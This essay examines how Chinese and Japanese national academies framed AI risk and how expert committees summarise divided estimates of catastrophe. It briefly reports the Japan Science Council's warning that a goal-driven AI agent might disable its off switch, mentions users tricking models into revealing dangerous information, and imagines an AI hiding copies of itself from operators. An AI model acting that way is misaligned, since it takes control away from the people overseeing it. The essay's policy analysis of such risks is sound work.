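All five reappear among the goals for 2020 in the State Council's plan, which Creemers, Webster and colleagues translated into English (*Full Translation*, 2017). The plan is much longer and covers much that Pan left out.

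| Subject | Pan's article | State Council's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Research directions | The five above | The same five, plus others such as brain-inspired and quantum computing |
| Size of the industry | Current Chinese markets, with no targets | A core AI industry worth over 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030 |
| Military use | No recommendation | Stronger national defence and sharing between civilian and military research |
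| Jobs and privacy | Nothing on possible harm | Both named as risks |
| Law and ethics | Nothing | First ethical norms by 2020 and first laws by 2025 |
| Superhuman AI | Unlikely within 60 years, except in specialised fields | No forecast, but a research goal of hybrid systems that match or exceed human intelligence |

Pan wrote that several famous scientists had warned that AI "could spell the end of the human race" or overtake people within a century, though both of his references for this are news stories about one scientist, Stephen Hawking. He cited the warnings as a sign of how much attention AI was getting and did not dispute them. Later in the article, he estimated that general AI that surpasses people was at least 60 years away, but gave no reason. Many AI researchers would have found that reasonable in 2016, but the estimate was important because a danger 60 years away gives little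 reason to start a research programme now. His only proposal that might bear on safety was for scientists and think tanks in different countries to cooperate on the "appropriate development" of AI.

### How much of the plan came from the academy?

The shared wording is strong evidence that the academy influenced the plan. Big data was widely discussed in 2016, but "cross-media" was a much less common term. Pan credited the idea to "Chinese scientists" and cited a 2008 paper he had co-written, so a phrase from his own field had become a national research priority. The plan's title also resembles his definition of AI 2.0 as "the new generation of AI". The overlap doesn't require officials to have read the article, which came out about three months after the ministry commissioned the academy to draft a strategy. Both texts probably drew on the same work.

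The people overlap too. Seventeen researchers led or helped to lead the project's groups. Nine of them, including the head of every group, later joined the committee that advised the government on carrying out the plan. (Two of the heads, Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning, also went on to lecture the Politburo on AI.)

The academy has a weaker claim to have put AI on the agenda. The State Council had already called for faster breakthroughs in core AI technology in its 2015 guidance on "Internet Plus", a programme for bringing the internet into other industries. Deng Zhidong, a professor at Tsinghua University, cited this guidance in *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* ("Recommendations on Developing China's AI Technology and Industry", 2016). He also noted that the chairmen of Baidu and iFlytek, two large Chinese AI companies, had used the annual political meetings in March 2016 to urge the government to make AI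 a national strategy, and that AlphaGo had prompted nationwide discussion. Deng wanted China to build an AI equivalent of Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and called talk of human extinction sensational.

The academy approved its project before AlphaGo's victory, so it was not simply reacting to the match. But the United States, Japan, Britain and France all produced national AI strategies in the same period without Pan's involvement, and China would very probably have done so too. The academy's clearest contribution was its list of five research directions, which government funding soon followed. The United Nations telecommunications agency described a major new Chinese research programme with the same five areas (ITU, 2017). In 2020 the Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*, a call for research proposals, repeated them and offered about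 560 million yuan for 22 research tasks. For projects on shared core technologies or practical applications, applicants had to raise at least two yuan elsewhere for every yuan from the state.

Participants have an interest in how this story is told. Pan (2018), in *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, summarised the plan's list of basic theories and then cited two of his own earlier articles for what the next generation of AI would be like. The evidence broadly supports him, but a memoir by someone who lost an argument during the drafting would be more valuable than his account. Influence over the plan also did not amount to control over Chinese AI, and a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford warned against treating the plan as the whole of the country's AI strategy.

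### Safety in the 2017 plan

The plan's safety provisions go well beyond anything in Pan's article. The State Council acknowledged that AI might disrupt employment, violate privacy and unsettle law and international relations. It promised that by 2025 China would be able to assess and control the security of AI systems. It also said officials would supervise both the design and the use of AI, make systems traceable so that someone could be held accountable, and prepare for emergencies. The day after the plan came out, Wang Zhigang, a vice-minister of science, stressed the same risks to the state news agency, according to *科技界声音* (2017) ("Voices from the Scientific Community"), a collection of press quotations.

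It is hard to tell how much of this concerned catastrophe, partly because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". Creemers and colleagues translate one passage as "safe, reliable, and controllable" and another as "secure and controllable". The closest the plan comes to addressing loss of control is a promise to study "robot alienation" with other countries. The phrase may refer to robots turning against their makers' purposes, but the State Council did not explain it. Where the plan ranks its concerns, employment comes first in the near term and social ethics comes first in the long term.

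Much of the section on law is also about growth. Its heading refers to rules "that promote the development of AI", and the State Council wanted safety laws for driverless cars and service robots so that companies could introduce them quickly. This is reasonable, because people are more likely to buy a driverless car if they trust the rules. But a government that regulates to speed up adoption will have trouble dealing with a danger that requires slowing down.

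The academy's part in these provisions is unclear. Pan's article contains nothing like them, which suggests that ministry officials or other experts supplied them, although the project may have discussed risk in unpublished papers. The academy took up the subject almost three years after the plan, when *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) surveyed Chinese work on privacy, safety and fairness in the same journal as Pan's article.

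In July 2017, the State Council wrote the risks named in the plan into policy, which put them at the second step on the four-step scale of uptake. A research programme organised around the academy's five directions was under way by the end of that year.

### The advisory committee

The plan called for a committee to study long-term strategic questions about AI and advise on major policy decisions. The science ministry announced the members on 15 November 2017. Pan headed the committee, and 16 of the other 26 members were also academicians from the two Chinese academies. The rest were three researchers, two professors and five people from industry, according to Murphy, who compiled profiles of the members for CSET, the Georgetown research centre.

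The minister-designate, Wang Zhigang, said the committee would advise on "major deployments" in AI. Min Wanli, one of the industry members, described a narrower role to a Chinese business newspaper, saying the committee would guide the government mainly on developing the AI industry. The two descriptions are compatible, and a committee with that remit could have raised a catastrophic risk if its members had wanted to.

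The public knows in detail who belongs to Pan's committee but almost nothing about its advice. Apart from the launch, Murphy found press reports of only one event that the full committee attended, a planning meeting in February 2019 with an office representing 15 ministries and commissions. A US academies committee ends its work by publishing a report, but outsiders can't tell whether Pan's committee met often and wrote many memos or was largely honorary.

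### Tan Tieniu's lecture to the legislature

In late 2018 Tan Tieniu, a senior academician, computer vision expert and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a lecture on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most of China's laws. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan 2018) contains a translation of the lecture.

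Tan began by dividing opinion about AI into two camps. The "angel camp" expected a new industrial revolution that would benefit everyone. The "devil camp" thought AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and feared it could start a third world war. He then told the legislators about *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on threats to digital, physical and political security that 14 institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI, had published that February.

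The legislators therefore heard about misuse from a senior scientist who cited a serious source. However, the order of Tan's presentation could easily have led a listener to place that source, the malicious-use report, in the devil camp. The report dealt with attacks that seemed plausible within about five years, such as automated hacking and weaponised drones, and its argument did not depend on machines starting a world war.

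Later Tan listed some common misconceptions about AI. One was that "within 30 years, robots will rule the world" and make people their slaves. Others were that AI consisted only of machine learning and that it had already reached the level of a five-year-old child. He said that such beliefs would harm the development of AI and that scientists had a duty to correct them. Few researchers would have defended the claim about robots in that form. Tan did not discuss the more careful worry that people could lose control of AI, which does not depend on a date or on slavery. He listed "loss of control over security" among possible social problems, but did not explain what he meant.

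Tan was calm mainly because general AI had barely begun. Existing systems did well at single tasks such as recognising faces, but were weak at abstraction and reasoning. This was a fair summary of the technology in 2018. Tan also warned the legislators against hype by describing these limits, and was just as hard on local governments and investors who had rushed into AI expecting quick profits.

Tan ended by recommending that China set realistic goals, strengthen basic research, build an independent technology base, get companies and universities to work together, train more specialists, share AI with poorer countries, write suitable laws and study AI's effects on society. Only the last two of these eight recommendations are mainly about risk, and neither deals with malicious use in particular. Tan thought China's AI laws lagged behind and that this lag might hold back innovation. He wanted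 research on AI's social effects partly to "eliminate the public's misunderstanding of and panic towards AI".

Tan used "controllable" in two senses in the lecture. When he called for "independent and controllable" technology, he meant that China should control its own supply of chips and software. The United States had recently banned sales of American parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and he treated the ban as a disaster that China had to avoid repeating. Elsewhere he applied the word to AI systems themselves. A search for "controllable" in Chinese policy papers would turn up both senses, but only the second concerns loss of control.

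The figures in the lecture also drew attention to competition rather than risk. Tan's colleagues had counted 1,325 high-quality papers on frontier AI topics from the United States and 248 from China. Neither he nor anyone else could offer a similar figure for the chance of a serious accident, so legislators who like numbers would have thought more about the gap with the United States.

### From AI 2.0 to "AI Plus"

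The Chinese Academy of Engineering was still identifying promising technologies in 2025. On 31 July its information and electronics division released a report on AI technologies for the next generation of information engineering, according to the University of Hong Kong, which took part in the launch (HKU, 2025). China Daily's *Chinese Academy of Engineering unveils list of key emerging AI technologies* (2025) counted 163 technologies within information engineering, 122 for other industries and disciplines, and 12 close to daily life. They include 6G communication, "super general-purpose agents", AI-assisted drug design and robots that act in the physical world.

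The China Daily article mentions nine of the list's 297 technologies. None of the nine is for safety, though some of the others may be. Yu Shaohua, an academician who spoke about the list, said it was meant to help the public understand AI's effects on society and to inform AI development plans. A list of technologies likely to become popular in the next five to ten years can do both without identifying which of them might be dangerous. For example, an agent that can carry out almost any task is a promising product, but it is also the kind of system that most worries people who fear losing control of AI.

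A month later the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy. Its stated aim, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, is to integrate AI with every part of the economy and society and bring about a "revolutionary leap in productivity". Academicians were quick to support it. Zhang Yaqin, a foreign member of the engineering academy, and Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre at the state planning commission, discussed the country's AI policy in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, on 27 August (Zhang and Huo, 2025).

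In March 2026 the academician Chen Xiaohong called AI "the 'new electricity' of the digital economy". China Daily's *'AI Plus' reshapes production paradigms* (2026) reports her example of a drug company that used AI to cut its monthly production scheduling from three days to under half an hour and raised output by 33%. Chen also asked for faster work on legal and ethical frameworks and a strong "security defense line to manage risks". She argued that innovation and safety control together would release AI's full economic momentum. Tan had made a similar argument to the legislature more than seven years earlier.

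Pan Jiaofeng, who runs the Chinese Academy of Sciences' policy institutes, described China's strengths similarly that month. He told Ouyang and Zhang (2026), in *NPC deputy Pan Jiaofeng*, that the country particularly emphasized using applications to drive innovation.

State media reporters collected these statements by asking about a government programme, either during the annual political meetings or just after the programme's launch. An academician with serious doubts would probably not have voiced them then, and an editor might not have printed them. The statements are therefore better evidence of what academicians say in support of policy than of what they believe.

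Some of the safety talk has become more specific. Gong Ke, who co-wrote the 2020 survey on AI ethics, gave an interview in July 2026 during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Xi Jinping had opened. CINGAI, the AI strategy institute Gong directs, published it as *环球时报英文版专访龚克教授* (2026). Gong said AI was moving from screens into machines that act in the physical world, and he expected this to create business opportunities and new problems of safety control. A robot injuring a factory worker is a familiar kind of industrial accident, and China already has ministries responsible for preventing those.

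## How committees turn disagreement into a single report

Tan Tieniu spoke for himself when he told China's legislators that robots were not about to enslave anyone, but an academy committee has to produce a text that all its members will sign. This works well on most subjects, because the members disagree about details and the evidence settles many of those disagreements. It works much less well when experts are divided over a danger that would be terrible and has no precedent.

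Experts are split over AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discusses one of the most careful attempts to measure the split. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

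### Ten members and three opinions

Suppose the ten members of an academy committee each privately estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe within a decade. Five say 0.1%, three say 1% and two say 20%. Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill a million people, a loss the government values at $10 trillion, or $10 million per life. The committee could summarize these estimates in at least three ways.

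| Summary figure | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Expected loss | Value of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.35% | 43,500 | $435 billion | $217.5 billion |
| Median | 0.55% | 5,500 | $55 billion | $27.5 billion |
| Minimum that all accept | 0.1% | 1,000 | $10 billion | $5 billion |

The choice between these figures would matter a great deal to a finance ministry, because a $20 billion programme that halves the risk is an obvious bargain at the mean, barely worth it at the median and a waste of money at the minimum.

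A committee that needs unanimity will tend to settle on the lowest estimate among its members. Suppose two of ten members put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, but all ten can accept only that it is at least 0.1%. The committee might then write that "a catastrophic outcome cannot be excluded". No member thinks that sentence is false, but an official who reads it cannot tell that two of them put the chance at 20%.

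The committee should not necessarily publish the mean, because the two highest estimates supply 92% of it, which makes it only about as good as those two people's judgement. If they are mistaken and the other eight are roughly right, the eight members' average of 0.44% is a better figure. The two may also have been chosen for their views, since academy staff who want a balanced panel on AI risk may well look for a famous pessimist. The mean would then depend partly on how many pessimists they invited. Replacing one of the two with another person who estimates 0.1% lowers the mean to 2.36%. The median is no safer, since the same replacement cuts it from 0.55% to 0.1%.

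Averaging also works best when people are estimating the same thing with different errors, like visitors to a fair guessing the weight of an ox. Someone who says 20% and someone who says 0.1% probably have different theories of how AI will develop, and neither theory predicts 4.35%. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) discusses why it is hard to find a middle ground between its view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warned that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

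However, an official would need to be very confident that the outliers are wrong to justify ignoring them. An official who gives them a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise trusts the other eight members, should still put the risk at about 2.4%, more than five times the eight members' average.

### Price's argument for a low bar

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks that public debate makes it far too easy to dismiss extreme risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Its main target was an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to present risks. The editors might have been right about AI, but they needed to be extremely sure before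 they dismissed the danger, and Price thought they could not have had the expertise to be that sure.

Price's example of how this goes wrong is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Six months earlier, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers first backed them, then overruled them after a NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while engineers at the agency thought the rate was about one in 100.

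Price concludes that the burden of proof lies with people who want to set a catastrophic risk aside, much as a criminal court puts it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. The comparison is loose because it sets a risk per flight against a risk to everyone over an unspecified period. But even the least worried members of the invented committee put the risk at one in a thousand, so all ten would find it too high to ignore by any standard close to Price's.

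The obvious objection is that anyone could then demand attention by describing an awful enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that people should consider who is giving the warning, and that some leading AI researchers claim probabilities that are far from tiny. This is reasonable, but the argument then depends on those researchers' estimates. As Price admits, the Thiokol engineers were in a much better position, because they had designed the system they were worried about.

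Price gives national academies a modest job. NASA had managers whose duty was to weigh the engineers' advice, but he saw no comparable institution for AI and thought respected scientific bodies had to help fill the gap. They could stand back from the dispute and remind everyone of the basic rules of risk management. An academy could do this in a page, without estimating anything. Applying those rules to its own committees would be harder, because their members have to agree.

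### Do climate assessments understate the danger?

Climate science offers some of the best evidence on whether expert committees play down extreme outcomes, because enough time has passed to compare their forecasts with measurements. The United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, brings scientists together to assess the research for governments. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reviewed earlier comparisons and found that the panel had underestimated several changes. In 2001, for example, the panel predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. A committee of the US academies' National Research Council concluded in 2009 that the panel's projections "may have been too conservative" in several areas.

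Scientists prize restraint, so they ask for more evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion than before accepting a mild one. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

The panel's 2007 report shows how rules of evidence can have the same effect. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than the models could explain. The panel added up what it could calculate well, such as melting glaciers and expanding seawater, and assumed that the flow of the ice sheets would stay roughly constant. It projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100 and explained what it had left out. It could instead have used the models anyway, made rough estimates by other methods, or presented its figure as a probable lower bound. The panel had a decent reason for its choice, because the rougher methods had not yet passed peer review. But soon afterwards,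 individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres, and a planner who used only the panel's range would not have prepared for faster ice flow.

A committee on AI would face this problem repeatedly. In a nuclear plant, engineers can list the ways that parts might fail and combine the probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that this method assumes people can identify most failures in advance, so it is a poor fit for AI systems that do many different things in open-ended settings. They found no agreement on the best current method. A committee that accepts only well-measured quantities could therefore quantify losses from fraud but not the risk of loss of control, and readers may assume that the unquantified risk is small.

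External review probably does little to correct this. Reviewers comment on what the draft says, and they find it easier to criticize an alarming sentence with thin evidence than a danger the draft omits.

Scientists also remember the criticism that follows a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA researchers warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and conservative newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman then promised no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic ozone hole formed in 2011.

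The evidence is mixed. The IPCC's first report predicted more warming and more sea-level rise than followed. Its 2007 assessment claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a serious error that got past several rounds of review. Târziu, Gusheva and colleagues (2024), in *What is the IPCC’s assessment style and what shaped it?*, note that a body claiming to speak for a whole science has little room for such mistakes, because each one damages every scientist's credibility. Brysse and colleagues also relied on the few cases where somebody had already checked old forecasts, and they offer professional restraint only as a plausible explanation.

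Climate assessments probably still have a mild bias towards undramatic conclusions, but it is less clear that AI committees would share it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who believes that may also find it easy to imagine AI destroying the world.

### A survey that leaves experts free to disagree

The Delphi method lets experts learn from one another without making them sign a common text. They answer questions anonymously, read the other answers and the reasons for them, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. The core team, from the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and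 214 people completed all three.

For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. An expert who expected moderate damage but saw a small chance of millions of deaths could record both. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The experts answered once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

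| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI systems with misaligned goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive race between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average exceeded 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical efforts, it stayed above 10% for five, including environmental harm and unemployment, and was at least 5% for all 24. These numbers are far higher than most academy reports would suggest.

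MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against adding the probabilities, because the categories overlap. For instance, a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both of the first two rows. The financial threshold is also much easier to reach than the human one. A single very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion, so some experts may have been thinking of expensive disruption rather than mass death.

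The sample probably leans towards worry. Of the 826 direct invitations and referrals that Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 led to a completed survey, and other participants volunteered. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so as few as 34 people rated some risks. About 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America. They were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a tested record, and earlier research suggests that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters.

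The headline figures are also means, so they have the weakness illustrated by the ten invented members. The published margin for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the average, and individual opinions vary much more widely. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. But Saeri and colleagues report this disagreement, and they have put all their data online so anyone can check the spread.

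### The case for caution

Academies have good reason not to publish every frightening estimate they collect, because governments listen to expert committees partly when the experts agree. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that the leading AI conference should build agreement the way the IPCC does. IPCC authors meet repeatedly to argue rather than vote, and where they can't agree, they describe the alternatives or use standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods. Governments then edit the summary line by line, though the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. The process is slow, but governments can't easily disown text they have approved.

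Bommasani concedes that seeking consensus can mean playing down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. He would start with narrower questions, such as which tests of AI models are reliable. Agreement on those would be valuable, but it would not resolve the disagreement about catastrophe.

Speculative risks can also take a committee's time away from present harms. If it spends half its meetings on loss of control, it has less time for biased hiring software or faked videos. Price answers that society should deal with both, and that rules made for one will often affect the other. That is right for a country, but a single committee has to divide a limited number of meetings between them.

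Some sceptics go further and reject the premises behind the high estimates. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the usual forecast into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far better than people at nearly every mental task, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They expected AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools, and thought people could stay in control without drastic policies. If they are right, measures that assume an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse.

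Their position in late 2026 gives more weight to rapid progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. In their first tests of open-ended research, which they plan to repeat regularly with better models, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. The three still think human institutions will set the pace of change.

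Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the probabilities themselves. Car insurers can count past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics and records of smaller impacts, but nobody has anything similar for human extinction from AI. A forecaster's track record doesn't help much either. They imagine a forecaster who knows every true probability but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that this person was worse than someone who reported the small probabilities correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of evidence on people who want governments to restrict AI, whereas Price puts it on people who want to dismiss the risk.

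These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different decisions. Price wants people to take a danger seriously, which might require only a study from an academy. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments limiting people's freedom based on a guess, for example by banning the open release of AI models. An academy could reasonably investigate a risk on little evidence but require much more before recommending a ban. It would still have to decide what to say about measures in between, such as compulsory safety tests.

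### What academies could do differently

The simplest change is to let dissenters write their own pages. The two committee members who say 20% could explain why, under their own names. The committee would lose some authority, since any official who dislikes the main conclusions can quote the dissent. Members who know they can write separately also have less reason to keep arguing with their colleagues, and the majority may be tempted to leave the whole subject to the dissenters' appendix.

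Committees could also publish the spread of estimates, such as "five members said 0.1%, three said 1% and two said 20%". This takes one line and doesn't require anyone to compromise. A secret poll before drafting starts would help, because members may not realise how divided they are. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, a survey of IPCC authors, found that authors who expected more warming than most and those who expected less both wrongly thought their views were typical.

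The drawback is that numbers look more reliable than they are. Newspapers will quote the 20% estimate, while AI companies will quote the 0.1%. Even well-informed readers interpret such figures very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. The report therefore needs to explain the reasons for each estimate, which makes it longer and leads to more arguments over the draft.

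Faster reports would help with a technology that can change a good deal while a full committee is still meeting. The US academies can work this way, as their three-author consultation on cyberattacks shows. But a small group's conclusions depend more on who is chosen. If staff drew three authors at random from the ten invented members, there would be a 47% chance of getting neither of the two who say 20%, and a 7% chance of getting both, who would then form the majority. Faster reports also give reviewers less time to catch a mistake like the one about the Himalayan glaciers.

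A divided committee could also list warning signs for officials to watch, following the if-then strategy of the US committee on AI and biology. For example, all ten hypothetical members might agree to raise their estimates if an AI system were caught hiding copies of itself from its operators. But someone has to keep watching for these signs, and most committees disband once their report is published.

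Narayanan and Kapoor prefer that governments choose policies that make sense whether the risk is large or negligible. With Bommasani, they now argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence. A divided committee could probably agree to recommend more of it. The two members who say 20% would sign, but they might reasonably add that more resilience is not nearly enough.

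## How Japan's academies framed generative AI

Japan's two academies published long reports on AI two weeks apart in February 2025. The Science Council of Japan warned that an AI system might disable its own off switch to finish a task, but left this warning out of its summary. The Engineering Academy of Japan judged the risk of bringing today's AI into society to be "extremely low". Neither report had much chance to influence Japan's first AI law. Ministers had developed the law with their own expert panels, and the cabinet approved the bill the day after the Science Council published.

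### What the Science Council left out of its summary

The Science Council's committee on informatics wrote its report on the Council's own initiative. In July 2024, before most of the drafting, Kurohashi, one of the committee's secretaries, presented the plan to colleagues in *生成AIに関する提言に向けて* ("Towards a Recommendation on Generative AI") (Kurohashi, 2024). He began with environmental damage, inequality and regional conflict, and argued that people from many backgrounds would have to solve these problems together, using open data and open science. He described generative AI as a force for social change. The committee was therefore thinking of AI largely as a way to solve problems before it wrote its chapter on threats.

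The Council published the result on 27 February 2025. According to the Council's *第26期で発出された提言、見解の一覧*, a list of its recommendations, this was only the second of its 2023–2026 term. The official English summary, *Towards a Society that Embraces and Utilizes Generative AI* (2025), names false output, fraud and disinformation, socially inappropriate answers, leaks of sensitive information, copyright infringement, defamation, threats to artists and disruption of cultural norms. The Council made four groups of recommendations:

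- **Research:** make generative AI a national strategic priority, support open projects and share more data.
- **Operation:** protect models from cyber and physical attacks, and respond quickly when something goes wrong.
- **Governance:** replace fixed rules with "agile" ones that government, companies and others keep revising, encourage people to cooperate with accident investigations, and compensate victims quickly.
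- **Education:** retrain workers and teach students to use AI critically.

The Council's *生成AIを受容・活用する社会の実現に向けて* (2025) raises catastrophic risk in three places, though its summary gives no sign of this. The first is about loss of control. An AI system given a goal can break it into smaller steps and carry them out, and the committee warned that these steps might include removing obstacles or disabling the stop switch. A system can't finish its job once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. The committee said that developers need to guard against such behaviour, but that it is hard to cover every case.

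The second passage is about users who trick a model into giving dangerous information. The committee noted that Western countries in particular worry about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. It said little about how such information might lead to an attack before moving on to biased remarks, hate speech and pornography. In the third passage, it warned that someone could use AI to write a program that does fatal damage to road traffic control or the banking system. It added that the threat of prison might not be enough to stop this.

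The three passages together take up less than a page of a 45-page document. The committee spent about two pages on the cost and difficulty of building large models. No heading in the recommendations chapter mentions off switches or weapons of mass destruction.

Part of the reason may be how the Council defined a safe model. It relied on AnswerCarefully, a set of examples that developers use to teach Japanese models how to handle harmful requests. Its twelve categories include hate speech, leaks of personal data, help with illegal acts, and false information. A request for a nerve agent recipe would fit under illegal acts. An AI agent that disables its off switch wouldn't fit anywhere, because the categories cover only what a model tells a user. The committee correctly wrote that the dataset covered many of the threats in its chapter, but loss of control was one of those it missed.

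The committee said that this kind of training can't guarantee safe behaviour even in principle, so developers also need outside checks on a model's inputs and outputs, and simulated attacks before release. These precautions would help against some catastrophic misuse. The committee limited its scope mainly to cyberspace, which excluded self-driving cars, factory automation, medical robots and all military uses of AI.

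### Who wrote the recommendation

The Science Council names ten committee members and 23 other contributors. Six of the 33 people had company posts. Chieko Asakawa was at IBM, and Yoshihisa Ijiri was at SB Intuitions, SoftBank's language model company. Daisuke Okanohara had co-founded Preferred Networks, which also builds language models. Hiroaki Sugiyama worked for the telecoms company NTT, where Naonori Ueda was a visiting fellow. Hiroki Habuka, a law professor, ran a consultancy called Smart Governance.

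Most of these companies would gain from a national strategy to promote generative AI. But a list of names can't show who wrote which passage, or whether anyone argued for removing the off switch from the summary. The companies' interests also don't explain everything in the text, since the Council asked private firms to disclose more information to the government and others, which few firms want to do.

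Eight of the 33 people involved, more than from all the companies combined, had posts at the National Institute of Informatics, a public laboratory that leads a project to build open Japanese language models. They included Kurohashi, the institute's director. In its first recommendation, the Council asked the government to strengthen support for open research and development. The eight knew from experience how hard it is to build a model without an American technology company's budget, and they also stood to benefit from the recommendation. None of the listed affiliations was in biosecurity or public health, which may explain why the passage on biological weapons is so short.

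### The Engineering Academy's report

The Engineering Academy of Japan started its project in March 2022, almost nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It first asked how Japan should use AI over fast mobile networks. A private foundation later paid for research on how generative AI was changing society and how people were managing its risks. According to the academy's *Research on Social Implementation and Risk Management of Advanced AI* (2025), the academy wanted to help Japan recover as a "technology-driven nation" and to work out its strengths and best strategy.

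The project's origins affected whom it consulted. In July 2024 its leaders visited University College London, Imperial College and the Royal Academy of Engineering, then a university, a biomedical institute and the chip company Qualcomm in San Diego. They later met online with researchers in Japan and with SoftBank. The full report, *「5G/6G時代のAI利活用戦略」* (2025) ("Strategy for Using AI in the 5G/6G Era"), lists no visits to or meetings with a leading developer of frontier AI or an AI safety institute. Its survey of foreign policy covers Britain's 2021 AI strategy but omits the British AI Safety Institute and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety.

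The Engineering Academy grouped its social concerns under nine headings: jobs, ethical decisions, discrimination, privacy, fake news, security, military use, loss of humanity, and the concentration of AI in a few companies or countries. Under security, it said in one sentence that developers should design and train AI carefully so that it doesn't act against human intentions. It added that the same applies to machines in general. Unlike the Science Council, it discussed weapons, and warned that automation might make wars easier to start. It did not mention biological, chemical or nuclear misuse.

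The academy was calm about loss of control mainly because of its views on consciousness. It wrote that an AI system might choose actions its makers did not intend once it became conscious. It argued that existing systems weren't conscious and that people had programmed or trained their behaviour, so people could control them and the risk of using them was extremely low. This argument is weak because a chess program blocks its opponent's attacks without being aware of anything, and the behaviour in the Science Council's off-switch example requires only a goal and some ability to plan.

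The academy also compared responsibility for AI to responsibility for a gun. It thought users, developers and manufacturers all had duties, and elsewhere it blamed most ethical problems on people who use AI for the wrong purpose or in the wrong conditions. This focus on misuse works well for fraud but is less useful for accidents in which everyone followed the instructions and the system still did something nobody wanted.

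The academy recommended that Japan make AI more transparent, reliable and general, give it more natural interfaces, and improve laws and education. It briefly mentioned avoiding loss of control as one benefit of transparency. It used "more general" to mean systems that automatically find and combine specialised tools, and hoped these systems would also reveal hidden hazards. They might, but a system that chooses its own tools also has more ways to do harm before anyone notices.

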